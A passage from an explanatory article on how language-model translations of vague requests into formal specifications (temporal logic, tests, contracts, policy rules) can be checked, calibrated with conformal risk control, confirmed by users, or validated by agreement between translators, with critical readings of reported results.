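One score comes from translating the formula back into English. A language model translates it without seeing the original instruction, and another compares the translation with that instruction, rating the logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning from 0 to 100. The score is one minus the average rating divided by 100, so a higher score means a worse match. One formula in the paper received ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68, which gives a score of 0.318.

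The other sign is disagreement between repeated translations. The program has the instruction translated five times and groups the logically equivalent formulas. If the largest group has three of the five, the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The final score is the average of the two signs' scores, here about 0.36.

The two scores catch different errors. For one of the logics, 77.8% of the formulas were wrong when repeated translations of an instruction disagreed, and 37.5% were wrong when they agreed. When the translations agreed, only the back-translation score could flag errors, and it did so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

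Wang and colleagues tested the method on three logics. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits such as "within the next 12 to 50 seconds". SpaTiaL adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlaps". The third was LTL. The error rates in this table are ranges across three levels of difficulty:

| | STL | SpaTiaL | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations that were wrong | 42–55% | 4–31% | 50–65% |
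| AUROC, repeated translation | 0.655 | 0.867 | 0.606 |
| AUROC, back-translation | 0.634 | 0.871 | 0.693 |
| AUROC, average of both | 0.706 | 0.920 | 0.712 |
| Accepted with a 10% error budget | 34.7% | 88.9% | 0% |

The logic alone may not explain these differences, because the SpaTiaL translator was a small model trained for the task, whereas GPT-5.2 was given only twenty examples for translating into STL and LTL. Longer instructions also weren't always harder. In LTL, GPT-5.2 made the most mistakes on the shortest instructions, where nearly all the difficulty is in arranging a few operators.

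### How many errors the program may accept

The program turns scores into decisions using conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Ordinary conformal prediction limits how often the right answer is missing from a list. Conformal risk control limits the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Here, the loss is 1 if the program accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains.

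With n calibration cases and an error budget α, the program chooses the highest threshold for which

(accepted errors in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and accepts every new formula that scores no higher. With 199 cases and a 5% budget, nine accepted errors are allowed, because (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. The program in effect sorts the 199 formulas by score, moves up from the lowest and stops before it reaches the tenth wrong one.

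This works because the threshold admits at most nine wrong formulas from the 199 old cases. If the program accepts a wrong formula for the new request, that formula must be among the ten lowest-scoring wrong formulas of all 200 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the new request is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance of this is at most 10/200, or 5%. As with KnowNo, bad scores make the program abstain more but don't break the guarantee.

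When many formulas have the same score, the program has to accept all of them or none. Five repeated translations can only give scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so all the unanimous formulas tie. In the STL test with 600 calibration cases, about 160 of the unanimous formulas were wrong, so repeated translation by itself could not meet a budget below 27%. With a 10% budget, it accepted nothing. Averaging in the back-translation score breaks up the ties, which lowered the smallest possible budget to about 5%.

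The error rate also depends on what the threshold is calibrated to do. Wang and colleagues tested the same scores with a threshold like KnowNo's, which aims to keep right answers rather than exclude wrong ones. On STL, it exceeded the error budget in 13 of 18 settings. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, conformal risk control stayed within the budget or within one standard error of it in all 18. Individual splits often exceeded the budget because the guarantee holds only on average.

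### Errors among the accepted formulas

A 5% budget is easy to misread as a promise that at most 5% of accepted formulas are wrong. It actually limits formulas that are both accepted and wrong to 5% of all requests. If the program accepts only 20% of requests, a quarter of the accepted formulas may be wrong:

0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

This is close to what happened with STL. With a 10% budget, the program accepted 34.7% of formulas. If it used its whole budget, as it nearly did in most tests, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong. That is better than the roughly 47% that would be wrong without selection, but few people would run a robot with that error rate. Within the same budget, a program that accepted formulas at random could have accepted 21%, and one with perfect scores could have accepted 63%.

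Results were much better on the hardest SpaTiaL instructions. The program withheld about 23% of the formulas, and the share of all requests for which it accepted a wrong formula fell from 30.9% to 8.8%. So nearly all the formulas it withheld were wrong, as were about 11% of those it accepted.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the two kinds of limit and provide methods for both. A limit on errors across all requests suits an organisation that can tolerate a fixed amount of harm, such as a warehouse that can absorb 50 bad runs in every 1,000 requests. A limit on errors per accepted case suits a system that should act only when the risk is low. Someone whose robot has just accepted an instruction needs the second kind, because the requests the program declined don't make the accepted one any safer.

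The per-accepted limit is harder to guarantee because, as the threshold rises, each additional correct formula lowers the error rate among accepted formulas and each additional wrong one raises it. Conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in only one direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact example in which an earlier rule for enforcing this kind of limit misses its target. Their method starts from a threshold already known to be safe by some margin and raises it a little. In tests on question answering, it accepted more answers than the starting threshold did, but it was very cautious where the margin was small.

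### Unfamiliar instructions

Both systems assume that new instructions resemble the calibration set. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They kept the old thresholds and gave the system 200 instructions for other kinds of work, such as relaying messages, answering people's questions and exploring a region. The success rates were 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, respectively.

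At the 99% target, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of formulas in which the user chose a symbol rose only from 4% to 6%. The system mostly didn't detect that its inputs were unfamiliar. Some failures may have been translations the user stopped, which are at least visible, but the paper doesn't separate these from wrong formulas.

SCP-NL2TL tries to filter out unfamiliar instructions before translating them. It represents each new instruction numerically and measures its distance from its nearest neighbours in a set of reference instructions. If that distance is greater than it was for nearly all the calibration instructions, the program sets the instruction aside. The filter should set aside at most 5% of familiar instructions, but it isn't guaranteed to catch unfamiliar ones.

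In the test, Wang, Luo and colleagues calibrated the program on STL instructions of one difficulty level and tested it on another, with a 10% error limit. Without the filter, accepted errors made up 6.4% to 15.1% of requests in the six mismatched settings and exceeded the limit in four, according to the paper's table. (Its text gives the range as 10.9% to 15.1%.) With the filter, five of the six were within the limit. The sixth stayed at 15.1% because the filter did not flag medium-difficulty instructions as unusual when the program was calibrated on the hardest ones.

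These results are hard to interpret, since two of the three settings without a mismatch also exceeded the allowed error rate, at 12.5% and 13.7%. After calibration on harder instructions, the program abstained in 32% to 40% of cases on the easiest ones, and many of the formulas it rejected were correct. All the instructions also came from the same benchmark, so the shift was much milder than a move from one household or workplace to another.

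### Whose reading is the reference?

A bigger problem with using either figure as a confidence level for a vague request is that both systems count a formula as correct if it is equivalent to the reference, which records how an annotator read the instruction. The guarantees therefore limit translation errors, but not how often the annotator's reading differs from what the user meant.

One instruction in *ConformalNL2LTL* tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". This could mean that the robot may start the delivery before it reaches street 4, or that it must reach street 4 first. The researchers chose the first reading as the reference and counted the second as an error. They acknowledge that this is a choice, and that the guarantee can fail if the robot's users read such instructions differently from the people who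 labelled the calibration set.

The benchmark behind *SCP-NL2TL* contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, and a score computed from the instruction and the formula can't determine which reference applies. The formula with a score of 0.318 illustrates this problem. With an alarm and a door in place of the benchmark's placeholders, the instruction is roughly that if the alarm sounds then the door is shut, and that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". In the translator's formula, the rule applies between 3 and 12 units from now, whereas in the reference the rule always applies, and the door must be shut from 3 to 12 units after each alarm. The translator's reading seems at least as natural, but it counts as an error.

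Repeated translation can reveal an ambiguity if the model's formulas reflect different readings. If all five reflect the same reading, they agree and the ambiguity goes undetected. Back-translation may not reveal it either, because a formula that captures one sensible reading can produce English that matches the instruction well.

Even an undisputed reference formula may be too loose. The red box formula requires the robot to pick up the red box and later put something down in storage, but that object doesn't have to be the red box. A robot could satisfy the formula by dropping the red box in the corridor and carrying a blue one to storage, though an efficient planner probably wouldn't. Vague words also stay vague after translation. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, a place name in a formula counts as true when the robot is "near" that place, so even a correct formula depends on someone's cutoff for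 "near".

Suppose the formula matches the reference 99% of the time, and the reference matches what the user meant 80% of the time. Then the formula matches what the user meant at least 79% of the time, and possibly not much more. Increasing the translation target from 99% to 99.9% would raise that minimum only to 79.9%.

Closing the gap would require different labels, but not necessarily different mathematics. Conformal risk control requires only a yes or no for each calibration case, whether "wrong" means "differs from the reference" or "leads to something the user would not accept". Each case could therefore consist of a request a real user made in their own words and situation, the formula the system produced, and the same user's verdict on the resulting behaviour. With 199 such verdicts, the rule above would again allow nine accepted errors for a 5% budget, but the 5% would now apply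 to failures to match the user's intent, on average over users like those in the calibration set.

ConformalNL2LTL would be harder to adapt, because it needs the correct symbol at every step, which most users couldn't supply.

A user's verdict on one run is not a verdict on the formula, because a formula usually permits many plans. Someone shown a robot putting the red box in storage would say yes and never learn about the blue box. To find out whether the formula is too loose or too strict, the user would need to see several runs, including odd ones that it permits and reasonable ones that it forbids.

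## Asking the user to approve tests instead of reading code

A user can review many runs of a short program much faster than many runs of a robot, because the program runs in an instant and its behaviour on one input fits on a line. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A language model typically writes a program for the first reading, with no mention of the second. A user who wanted the second might miss this when reading the code, and a user who can't program couldn't tell from the code at all, but either could say which list they wanted.

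### From single examples to complete specifications

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. These range from a single example to a full description of the program:

| Specification | Example | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | Wrong results on the tested inputs |
| Run-time assertion | A line of code that raises an error if the result contains a number that was repeated in the input | Violations on any input that comes up in use, but only when they happen |
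| Logical contract | The same rule in a language with a verifier, plus a proof | Violations on every possible input, before the program runs |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a network message format, from which a tool generates the code | Any difference between the code and the description |

Dafny is a language of the third kind. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) explains that Dafny's verifier checks code against conditions the developer states for inputs, outputs and loops. Language models can now do much of the proving. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which the coding agent Claude Code writes the proof and revises it when the verifier reports errors.

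As with the folder of old files in the first section, even a proof doesn't help if the specification captures the wrong reading. According to Lahiri, only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so the system should save its questions for inputs on which plausible programs disagree. (The next section covers systems that accept a specification without asking the user.)

### One round of questions

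Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, which does this for single Python functions:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test.
3. It picks the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
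4. If the user says yes, it discards the programs that give a different output. If the user says no, it discards the programs that give this one. The user can also answer that the function isn't meant to handle the input, and then it discards nothing.
5. After a few questions, it shows the user the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the model's tests they pass, along with the tests the user approved.

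In a variant, the user supplies the right output when the proposed one is wrong, so TiCoder can discard every program that gives a different output.

To find the most even split, TiCoder divides the smaller group by the larger:

score(test) = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the programs agree.

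Suppose the model writes 20 programs for "remove duplicates", and the user wants every repeated number gone:

| Programs | Result for [3,1,3] | Result for [1,2,3,2,4] |
|---|---|---|
| 12 keep the first copy of each number | [3,1] | [1,2,3,4] |
| 3 keep one copy and sort the list | [1,3] | [1,2,3,4] |
| 5 drop every repeated number | [1] | [1,3,4] |

Suppose the model proposes two tests. The first says that [3,1,3] gives [3,1]. Twelve programs pass it and eight fail, for a score of 8/12, or 0.67. The second says that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4], and it scores 5/15, or 0.33. TiCoder asks about the first test because it scores higher. The user says no, which removes the 12 programs that passed, and the share that match the user's reading rises from 5/20 (25%) to 5/8 (62.5%). TiCoder then asks about the second test, the user says yes, and the share rises to 100%.

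Reporting these shares as confidence would be a mistake. The 62.5% is a correct probability only if the model writes programs for each reading as often as users mean it, and if users never answer wrongly. There is no particular reason to expect the first condition to hold, because the shares reflect the model's training data. Sampling 2,000 programs instead of 20 would make the shares more stable but no better calibrated.

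It may also happen that none of the programs a model writes do what the user meant. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a program that copies a file from one path to another, for use in managing remote machines. They meant a copy within the remote machine, but every program copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one. A method like TiCoder's would not have asked the user where the file comes from, because the programs all agreed on that.

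The second condition matters too. If users answer wrongly 10% of the time, the figure after the first answer is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1) = 0.54

instead of 0.625, and there is a 14% chance that the 12 discarded programs had the right reading. Even a correct 100% would cover only the reading. All five remaining programs might crash on an empty list. The share could still serve as a score for the conformal methods in the previous sections, which don't need accurate probabilities.

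### Fifteen programmers and three small tasks

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri's article describes them all as professional developers. Each programmer did three small tasks, such as choosing a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and used a different assistant for each. For a given task, all the assistants started from the same five programs, one correct and four with bugs made by GPT-3.5.

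The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked the programmer to approve or reject two tests, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third gave only the input of each test and asked for the output. The programmer then had to say which program was correct, if any.

| | Shown all five programs | Approved or rejected tests | Supplied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
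| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Self-reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The gain in correct judgements over the first assistant was statistically significant only for approving or rejecting tests. The drop in workload was significant for both kinds of question, and the differences in time were not significant for either.

The study had only about 15 judgements per assistant, so an observed 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 95%. The researchers also chose the tests so that correct answers would remove one or two of the five programs. Having fewer programs makes the choice easier by itself, since a random pick is right 20% of the time among five programs, 25% among four and 33% among three.

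A bigger limitation for vague requests is that the programmers didn't have their own intent. The researchers told them what each function should do and answered questions about it, so the study measured how well people recognise a program that fits a description. It didn't test whether TiCoder helps someone who has worded their own request vaguely.

The third assistant also showed how easily people get an output wrong. In the missing-number task, the function counts from 0, so the right answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, while everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, and Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need an option to skip a question.

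### Simulated users

To test TiCoder on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a program that looked up each answer by running a hidden reference solution. They used two sets of short Python problems, MBPP with 427 and HumanEval with 164. For each problem, a model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. These are the results for GPT-4-32k, one of seven models:

| Share of problems solved | MBPP | HumanEval |
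|---|---|---|
| One program, no questions | 67.1% | 60.7% |
| Top program after one yes-or-no answer | 81.6% | 76.1% |
| Top program after five yes-or-no answers | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Top program after five answers with corrected outputs | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| At least one correct program among the 100 | 87.4% | 89.0% |

Most of the gain came with the first answer. Some of that gain may be due to ranking, since TiCoder also puts the programs that pass the most tests first, while the figure without questions is for an unranked program. The last row is an upper limit because in 12.6% of the MBPP problems, none of the 100 programs was correct, so no answer from the user could have led to a correct one. The sum in the first section has the same problem when its list of readings is incomplete.

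The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five answers, but the gains in its results table average about 33 points with corrected outputs and 26 with yes-or-no answers. Even these are upper bounds, because the simulated user never makes a mistake.

Some questions are also wasted. For one function that fails on an empty list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so it came out at 8/11, the highest of any test. But the function isn't meant to handle empty lists, so the answer removed none of the programs.

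### Scoring a specification before any code exists

Approved tests specify what the code should do only for the inputs they include. A contract covers every input, but it can be too strict or too loose. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) shows how to measure both problems without a program, using only a few inputs whose correct outputs are known.

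A contract is too strict if it rejects a known correct output. Lahiri's tool tests whether a contract is too loose by altering each correct output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element from a list or inserting a random number. The score is the share of altered outputs that the contract rejects. A contract that allows everything accepts every correct output but scores 0.

GPT-4 wrote one of the contracts in the test, for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. The researchers who built the dataset had labelled this contract strong. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the contract accepts the correct result, [4,5], but it also accepts [4], [5] and an empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include all the common elements. It scored 0.6. The fix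 is to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

Lahiri found at least two more contracts labeled "strong" that were too loose. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, and it accepted any number at least that large. In a few other cases, the contract was fine and the "known correct" output was wrong. Someone copying the tests had written 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5. Most of the other contracts scored in line with their human labels, with strong ones above 0.66 and weak ones below. The tool could check only 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, partly because the verifier doesn't work well when applying some kinds of rule to concrete values.

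Loose contracts are easy to write. Lahiri's 2026 article gives one for the second reading of "remove duplicates". Every number in the result must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the result. For [1,2,3,2,4], this contract accepts [1,3,4] but also [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. The tool would catch this flaw only if one of its random alterations inserted a second copy of a number.

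A high score is therefore not the probability that the contract matches the user's intent. The score also depends on whose outputs count as correct. In the same dataset, GPT-4 wrote a contract that required keeping one copy of each duplicate, and the tool rejected it because the dataset's tests expected repeated numbers to be removed altogether. The contract would have passed tests from someone who wanted one copy kept. The tests that a user approves in TiCoder could supply the known outputs, so the user's answers about a few examples would also help check a contract that covers all inputs.

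### Assertions that catch real bugs

A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result, and many programming languages can check one each time the function runs. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had language models write postconditions from descriptions of functions.

On 164 short Python problems, the researchers found a trade-off between being correct and catching bugs. When they asked GPT-4 for a postcondition without limiting its scope, 63% were correct, meaning that the reference solution satisfied them on all the tests. The correct ones caught 85% of a set of buggy programs on average. When they asked for a simple postcondition covering one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but these caught only 52% on average. Among the simple ones, those that checked the result's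 type, such as whether it was a whole number, caught 27% of the bugs on average, and those that required the result to equal some expression caught 89%.

They then tried Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from real Java projects. One bug made a function that wraps text sometimes produce lines longer than the requested width. Its documentation described the width as the number of characters per line. GPT-4 turned this into an assertion that no line may exceed the width, and the assertion caught the bug.

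The generated postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, about one in eight. That total combines ten attempts from each pairing of two models and two prompts, so up to 40 postconditions per function. The best single pairing caught 47 bugs (9%), and GPT-4 working from the documentation without the code caught 35 (7%).

A developer would also have to filter out the incorrect postconditions. Between 32% and 39% of GPT-4's individual postconditions compiled and held on the repaired code. Of those that compiled, about half were wrong. The researchers could identify the correct ones because they had the repaired version of each function. A developer looking for an unknown bug wouldn't have that version, so someone who knows what the function should do would have to review the postconditions. The models tested were from 2023, and newer ones may write better postconditions.

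### Only the user can confirm a specification, and users make mistakes

Councilman and colleagues argue that the user has to check the specification, because only the user knows the intent and the only other evidence, the request, has no precise meaning. They therefore propose a formal query language, which reads almost like English but has an exact definition. Their system, Astrogator, uses one for Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. A typical query is `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The user reads and confirms the query, and a verifier checks the generated program against it.

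A user may still approve a query that doesn't match what they want. To make this less likely, the query language avoids details that require specialist knowledge. For example, the user confirms "install numpy", and a hand-built database supplies the package's name on each operating system. When a program makes a choice the query left open, such as who owns a new file, Astrogator can list that choice for the user to check.

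The researchers had six models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of the programs passed their tests. Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the programs it accepted, 79.8% were correct.

Of the 70 incorrect programs Astrogator accepted, 49 were for one task, copying a file, where the models used the wrong computer as the source. Astrogator accepted these because the result would be right if the controlling computer had a file with the same contents. It did list this assumption, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake. Without that task, 93% of the accepted programs were correct. But the researchers wrote all the queries themselves and didn't test the system with users, so these figures leave out errors in translating a request into a query and in approving the query.

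Councilman and colleagues are right that nobody else can settle what the user meant, but this doesn't make the user's approval reliable. Its value depends on how often users approve specifications that are wrong. Suppose 80% of a system's specifications match the intent, and users approve 95% of those. If they also approve 10% of the wrong ones, the share of approved specifications that are right is

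(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 97%

If they approve half of the wrong ones, it is only 88%, not much better than the 80% without any approval.

There is little evidence on how often users approve wrong specifications. In one task of the TiCoder study, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone asked to approve or reject them rejected both, but that was only about five people. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have missed the error if the test for [1,2,4,6] had proposed 3, the answer half of the other group came up with themselves. A formal query is also harder to judge than a single example, because it covers every case at once.

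A company could measure how often users approve wrong specifications by occasionally showing them one that it knows is wrong for their request. If none of about 60 users, each with a different request, approved the wrong specification, the company could be 95% confident by the 3/n rule that the rate is below 5%.

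## Accepting a specification only when independent translations agree

Often no user is available to check a specification, for example when an agent works overnight or a chatbot answers thousands of customers a day. The system can have several language models translate the same text, or one model translate it several times, and accept a specification only if the translations agree. The more often the translators make the same mistake, the less confidence their agreement justifies.

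### What agreement is worth

Suppose two translators each get 20% of requests wrong, and any two wrong translations of the same request are identical. If the errors are independent, both translators are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of requests and both are right on 64%. They agree on 68% of requests, and 64/68 = 94% of the translations they agree on are right. If the translators fail on exactly the same requests, they always agree, and only 80% of the translations are right, the same as with one translator.

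| Requests both get wrong | Requests they agree on | Agreed formulas that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 12% (partly overlapping) | 84% | 86% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 100% | 80% |

Translators agree more often as their errors overlap more, so frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that the translations are right. Varied mistakes help, because translators that make different mistakes disagree, and the system then abstains. If the errors are independent and two wrong translations match only a quarter of the time, 98% of the formulas the translators agree on are right.

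Language models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better translators will therefore make fewer mistakes, but may share a larger fraction of them.

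Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and estimated how many patterns two models' texts share by measuring how much more compactly a computer can store the texts together than separately. After adjusting for the mix of characters in the texts, they found that pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the overlap in errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Neither study tested translation into logic, which allows far more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question.

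### When the most common formula is wrong

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.6-Flash, write 30 formulas for a programming task. The task is to find the largest index at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or return −1 if there is none. Five formulas were right, but eight had the same mistake, so a vote would choose the wrong formula.

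The wrong formula is too loose because it accepts either the right index or −1. For the list [6,0,1,2,3], the answer should be 1, because the 0 at index 1 (counting from 0) is smaller than the 6 before it. But a buggy program that never checks index 1 would return −1 and pass.

Taking more samples wouldn't help. If the model writes this wrong formula 27% of the time and the right one 17% of the time, a vote among 3,000 samples is almost certain to choose the wrong one.

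### Writing the formula in two languages

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write the formula in two unfamiliar languages with different structures, so that it is less likely to make the same mistake in both. They call these "contrapuntal languages", after musical counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together. The method uses a solver, a program that can often prove two formulas equivalent or find a case where they differ:

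1. The model writes ten formulas for the task in ordinary logic. Some or all of them may be wrong.
2. A program cuts each formula into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from one way of cutting become the words of one small language, and those from the other way become the words of a second. Both languages can express all ten formulas.
3. The solver chooses the cuts so that each formula has a different structure in the two languages. Relabelling the words of one version can then never produce the other.
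4. The model translates the task ten times into each language.
5. The system accepts a formula only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

The wrong formula above might take three words in one language: "−1 or…", "a drop at this index and…", and "the largest such index". In the other language it might take four, because "and" and "a drop at this index" are separate words.

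How well the method works depends on which two languages it uses. In a simpler version, Dai and colleagues built each language from a different half of the initial formulas. On the list task, one language produced seven copies of the wrong formula and no right one. The other produced seven right formulas and also the wrong one, so the two languages agreed only on the wrong formula. Across all tests, the share of accepted formulas that were right was 15% lower, in relative terms, than with the full method.

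### How many accepted formulas were right

The researchers tested the method on 161 short Python tasks (HumanEval+) and 175 harder problems from programming competitions (LiveCodeBench). They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, running the latter both with and without extended reasoning. A formula counted as right if it accepted the known correct outputs and rejected every buggy program in the test.

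They compared the method with voting and with back-translation, for which they followed Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. These are averages over the three model set-ups. A task can have several accepted formulas, so the table also gives the share that were right when every task counts equally:

| | Voting | Back-translation | Two languages |
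|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval+** | | | |
| Accepted formulas that were right | 52% | 49% | 60% |
| The same, with tasks counted equally | 33% | 37% | 51% |
| Tasks with an accepted formula | 73% | 65% | 30% |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | |
| Accepted formulas that were right | 43% | 28% | 57% |
| The same, with tasks counted equally | 20% | 18% | 47% |
| Tasks with an accepted formula | 49% | 52% | 9% |

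The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 12.0% and 42.9% in the share of accepted formulas that were right, compared with whichever alternative did best in each set-up. In absolute terms, the share rose from about 55% to 60% on HumanEval+ and from 43% to 57% on LiveCodeBench. Most of the LiveCodeBench gain came from GPT-5.4 mini, where the share rose from 26% to 50%. On HumanEval+, back-translation did slightly better than the two-language method when Qwen used extended reasoning.

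An accepted formula is therefore still wrong about 40% of the time, or about half the time if each task counts equally. The main benefit of the two-language method is that it abstains more often. On HumanEval+, it produced a wrong formula for about 15% of tasks, compared with roughly half for voting. But it also produced a right formula for fewer tasks, about 15% compared with roughly 24%. On LiveCodeBench, it accepted a formula in only about 46 of 525 attempts, so the rates there are uncertain.

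On HumanEval+, the accepted formulas caught 98.6% of the buggy programs, while those of the strongest alternative caught 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, at 96.2% against 78.3%. However, these figures leave out the many accepted formulas that rejected a correct output or on which the solver ran out of time. With Qwen on LiveCodeBench, these made up 36% of the accepted formulas with extended reasoning and 44% without. If a formula rejects the correct output for some input, a program that satisfies the formula must return a different output, unless the formula rules out that input altogether.

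The errors still overlapped. On HumanEval+, two wrong formulas for the same task were equivalent 25.2% of the time when the model wrote both in ordinary logic, and 21.9% of the time when it wrote one in each of the two languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Because the drop on HumanEval+ is small, part of the improvement there may have come from the fragments, which give the model useful pieces to build with.

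### Amazon's confidence setting

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses agreement between translations as its confidence score. It became generally available in August 2025 and is meant for companies whose chatbots answer questions about written rules. The service first translates a company's policy document into logical rules. Whenever the chatbot answers a question, the service translates the exchange into facts and a claim, and a solver checks the claim against the rules.

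AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a full-time employee of 18 months who asks a chatbot about parental leave. The chatbot says the employee is eligible. The policy grants leave to full-time staff who have been employed for more than 12 months, so the service marks the answer as valid.

Several language models translate each exchange independently, and the confidence score is the share whose translations mean the same thing. The company sets the minimum score, from 0 to 1. The researchers who built the service describe a version with three models, all of which must agree by default. The score can then only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a minimum of 0.7 has the same effect as one of 0.99.

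When agreement between translations falls below the threshold, the service reports that the text is ambiguous. It returns up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios showing how they differ in practice. The company can use these to ask the customer what they meant or to improve the policy's definitions.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, claim that the service "exceeds 99% soundness". In a later version of that paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They tested the service on 563 questions with answers, three times each:

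| | One translation | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Other answers approved (of 558) | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Approvals that were right | 92.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% |

Like the error budgets for translation into temporal logic, the 99.4% figure is based on wrong acceptances as a share of all requests. A system can therefore score well by rarely approving an answer. In this test, a program that approved 3% of answers at random would have reached 99%. For a customer who has just received an approved answer, the relevant figure is 94.4%, which means that approvals with a confidence score of 1.0 were wrong 5.6% of the time.

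An and colleagues chose soundness because chatbot operators asked how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. They accept that the service approved only 14.9% of valid answers, since a chatbot can revise the rest or pass them to staff. But "accuracy at detecting correct responses" suggests ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, which was 42.4% when all three models had to agree.

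Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also almost half of the right ones. The single translation approved 4.8% of the bad answers. If three models each had that error rate and their errors were independent, all three would approve about one bad answer in 9,000. In the test, they approved one in 56. Some of these shared errors may come from the policy rules rather than the translators. All three models used the same machine-written rules, which nobody had corrected for this test, so a mistake in the rules could lead all three to approve the same bad answer.

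In a small study of an airline's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand took several hours. Before the corrections, the service approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. Afterwards it approved 20, all correctly, although by the 3/n rule the true error rate could still be as high as 15%. The review also found ambiguities in the policy. For example, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Only the airline can resolve this ambiguity, even if all the models agree on an interpretation.

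### Ambiguous text or a weak translator?

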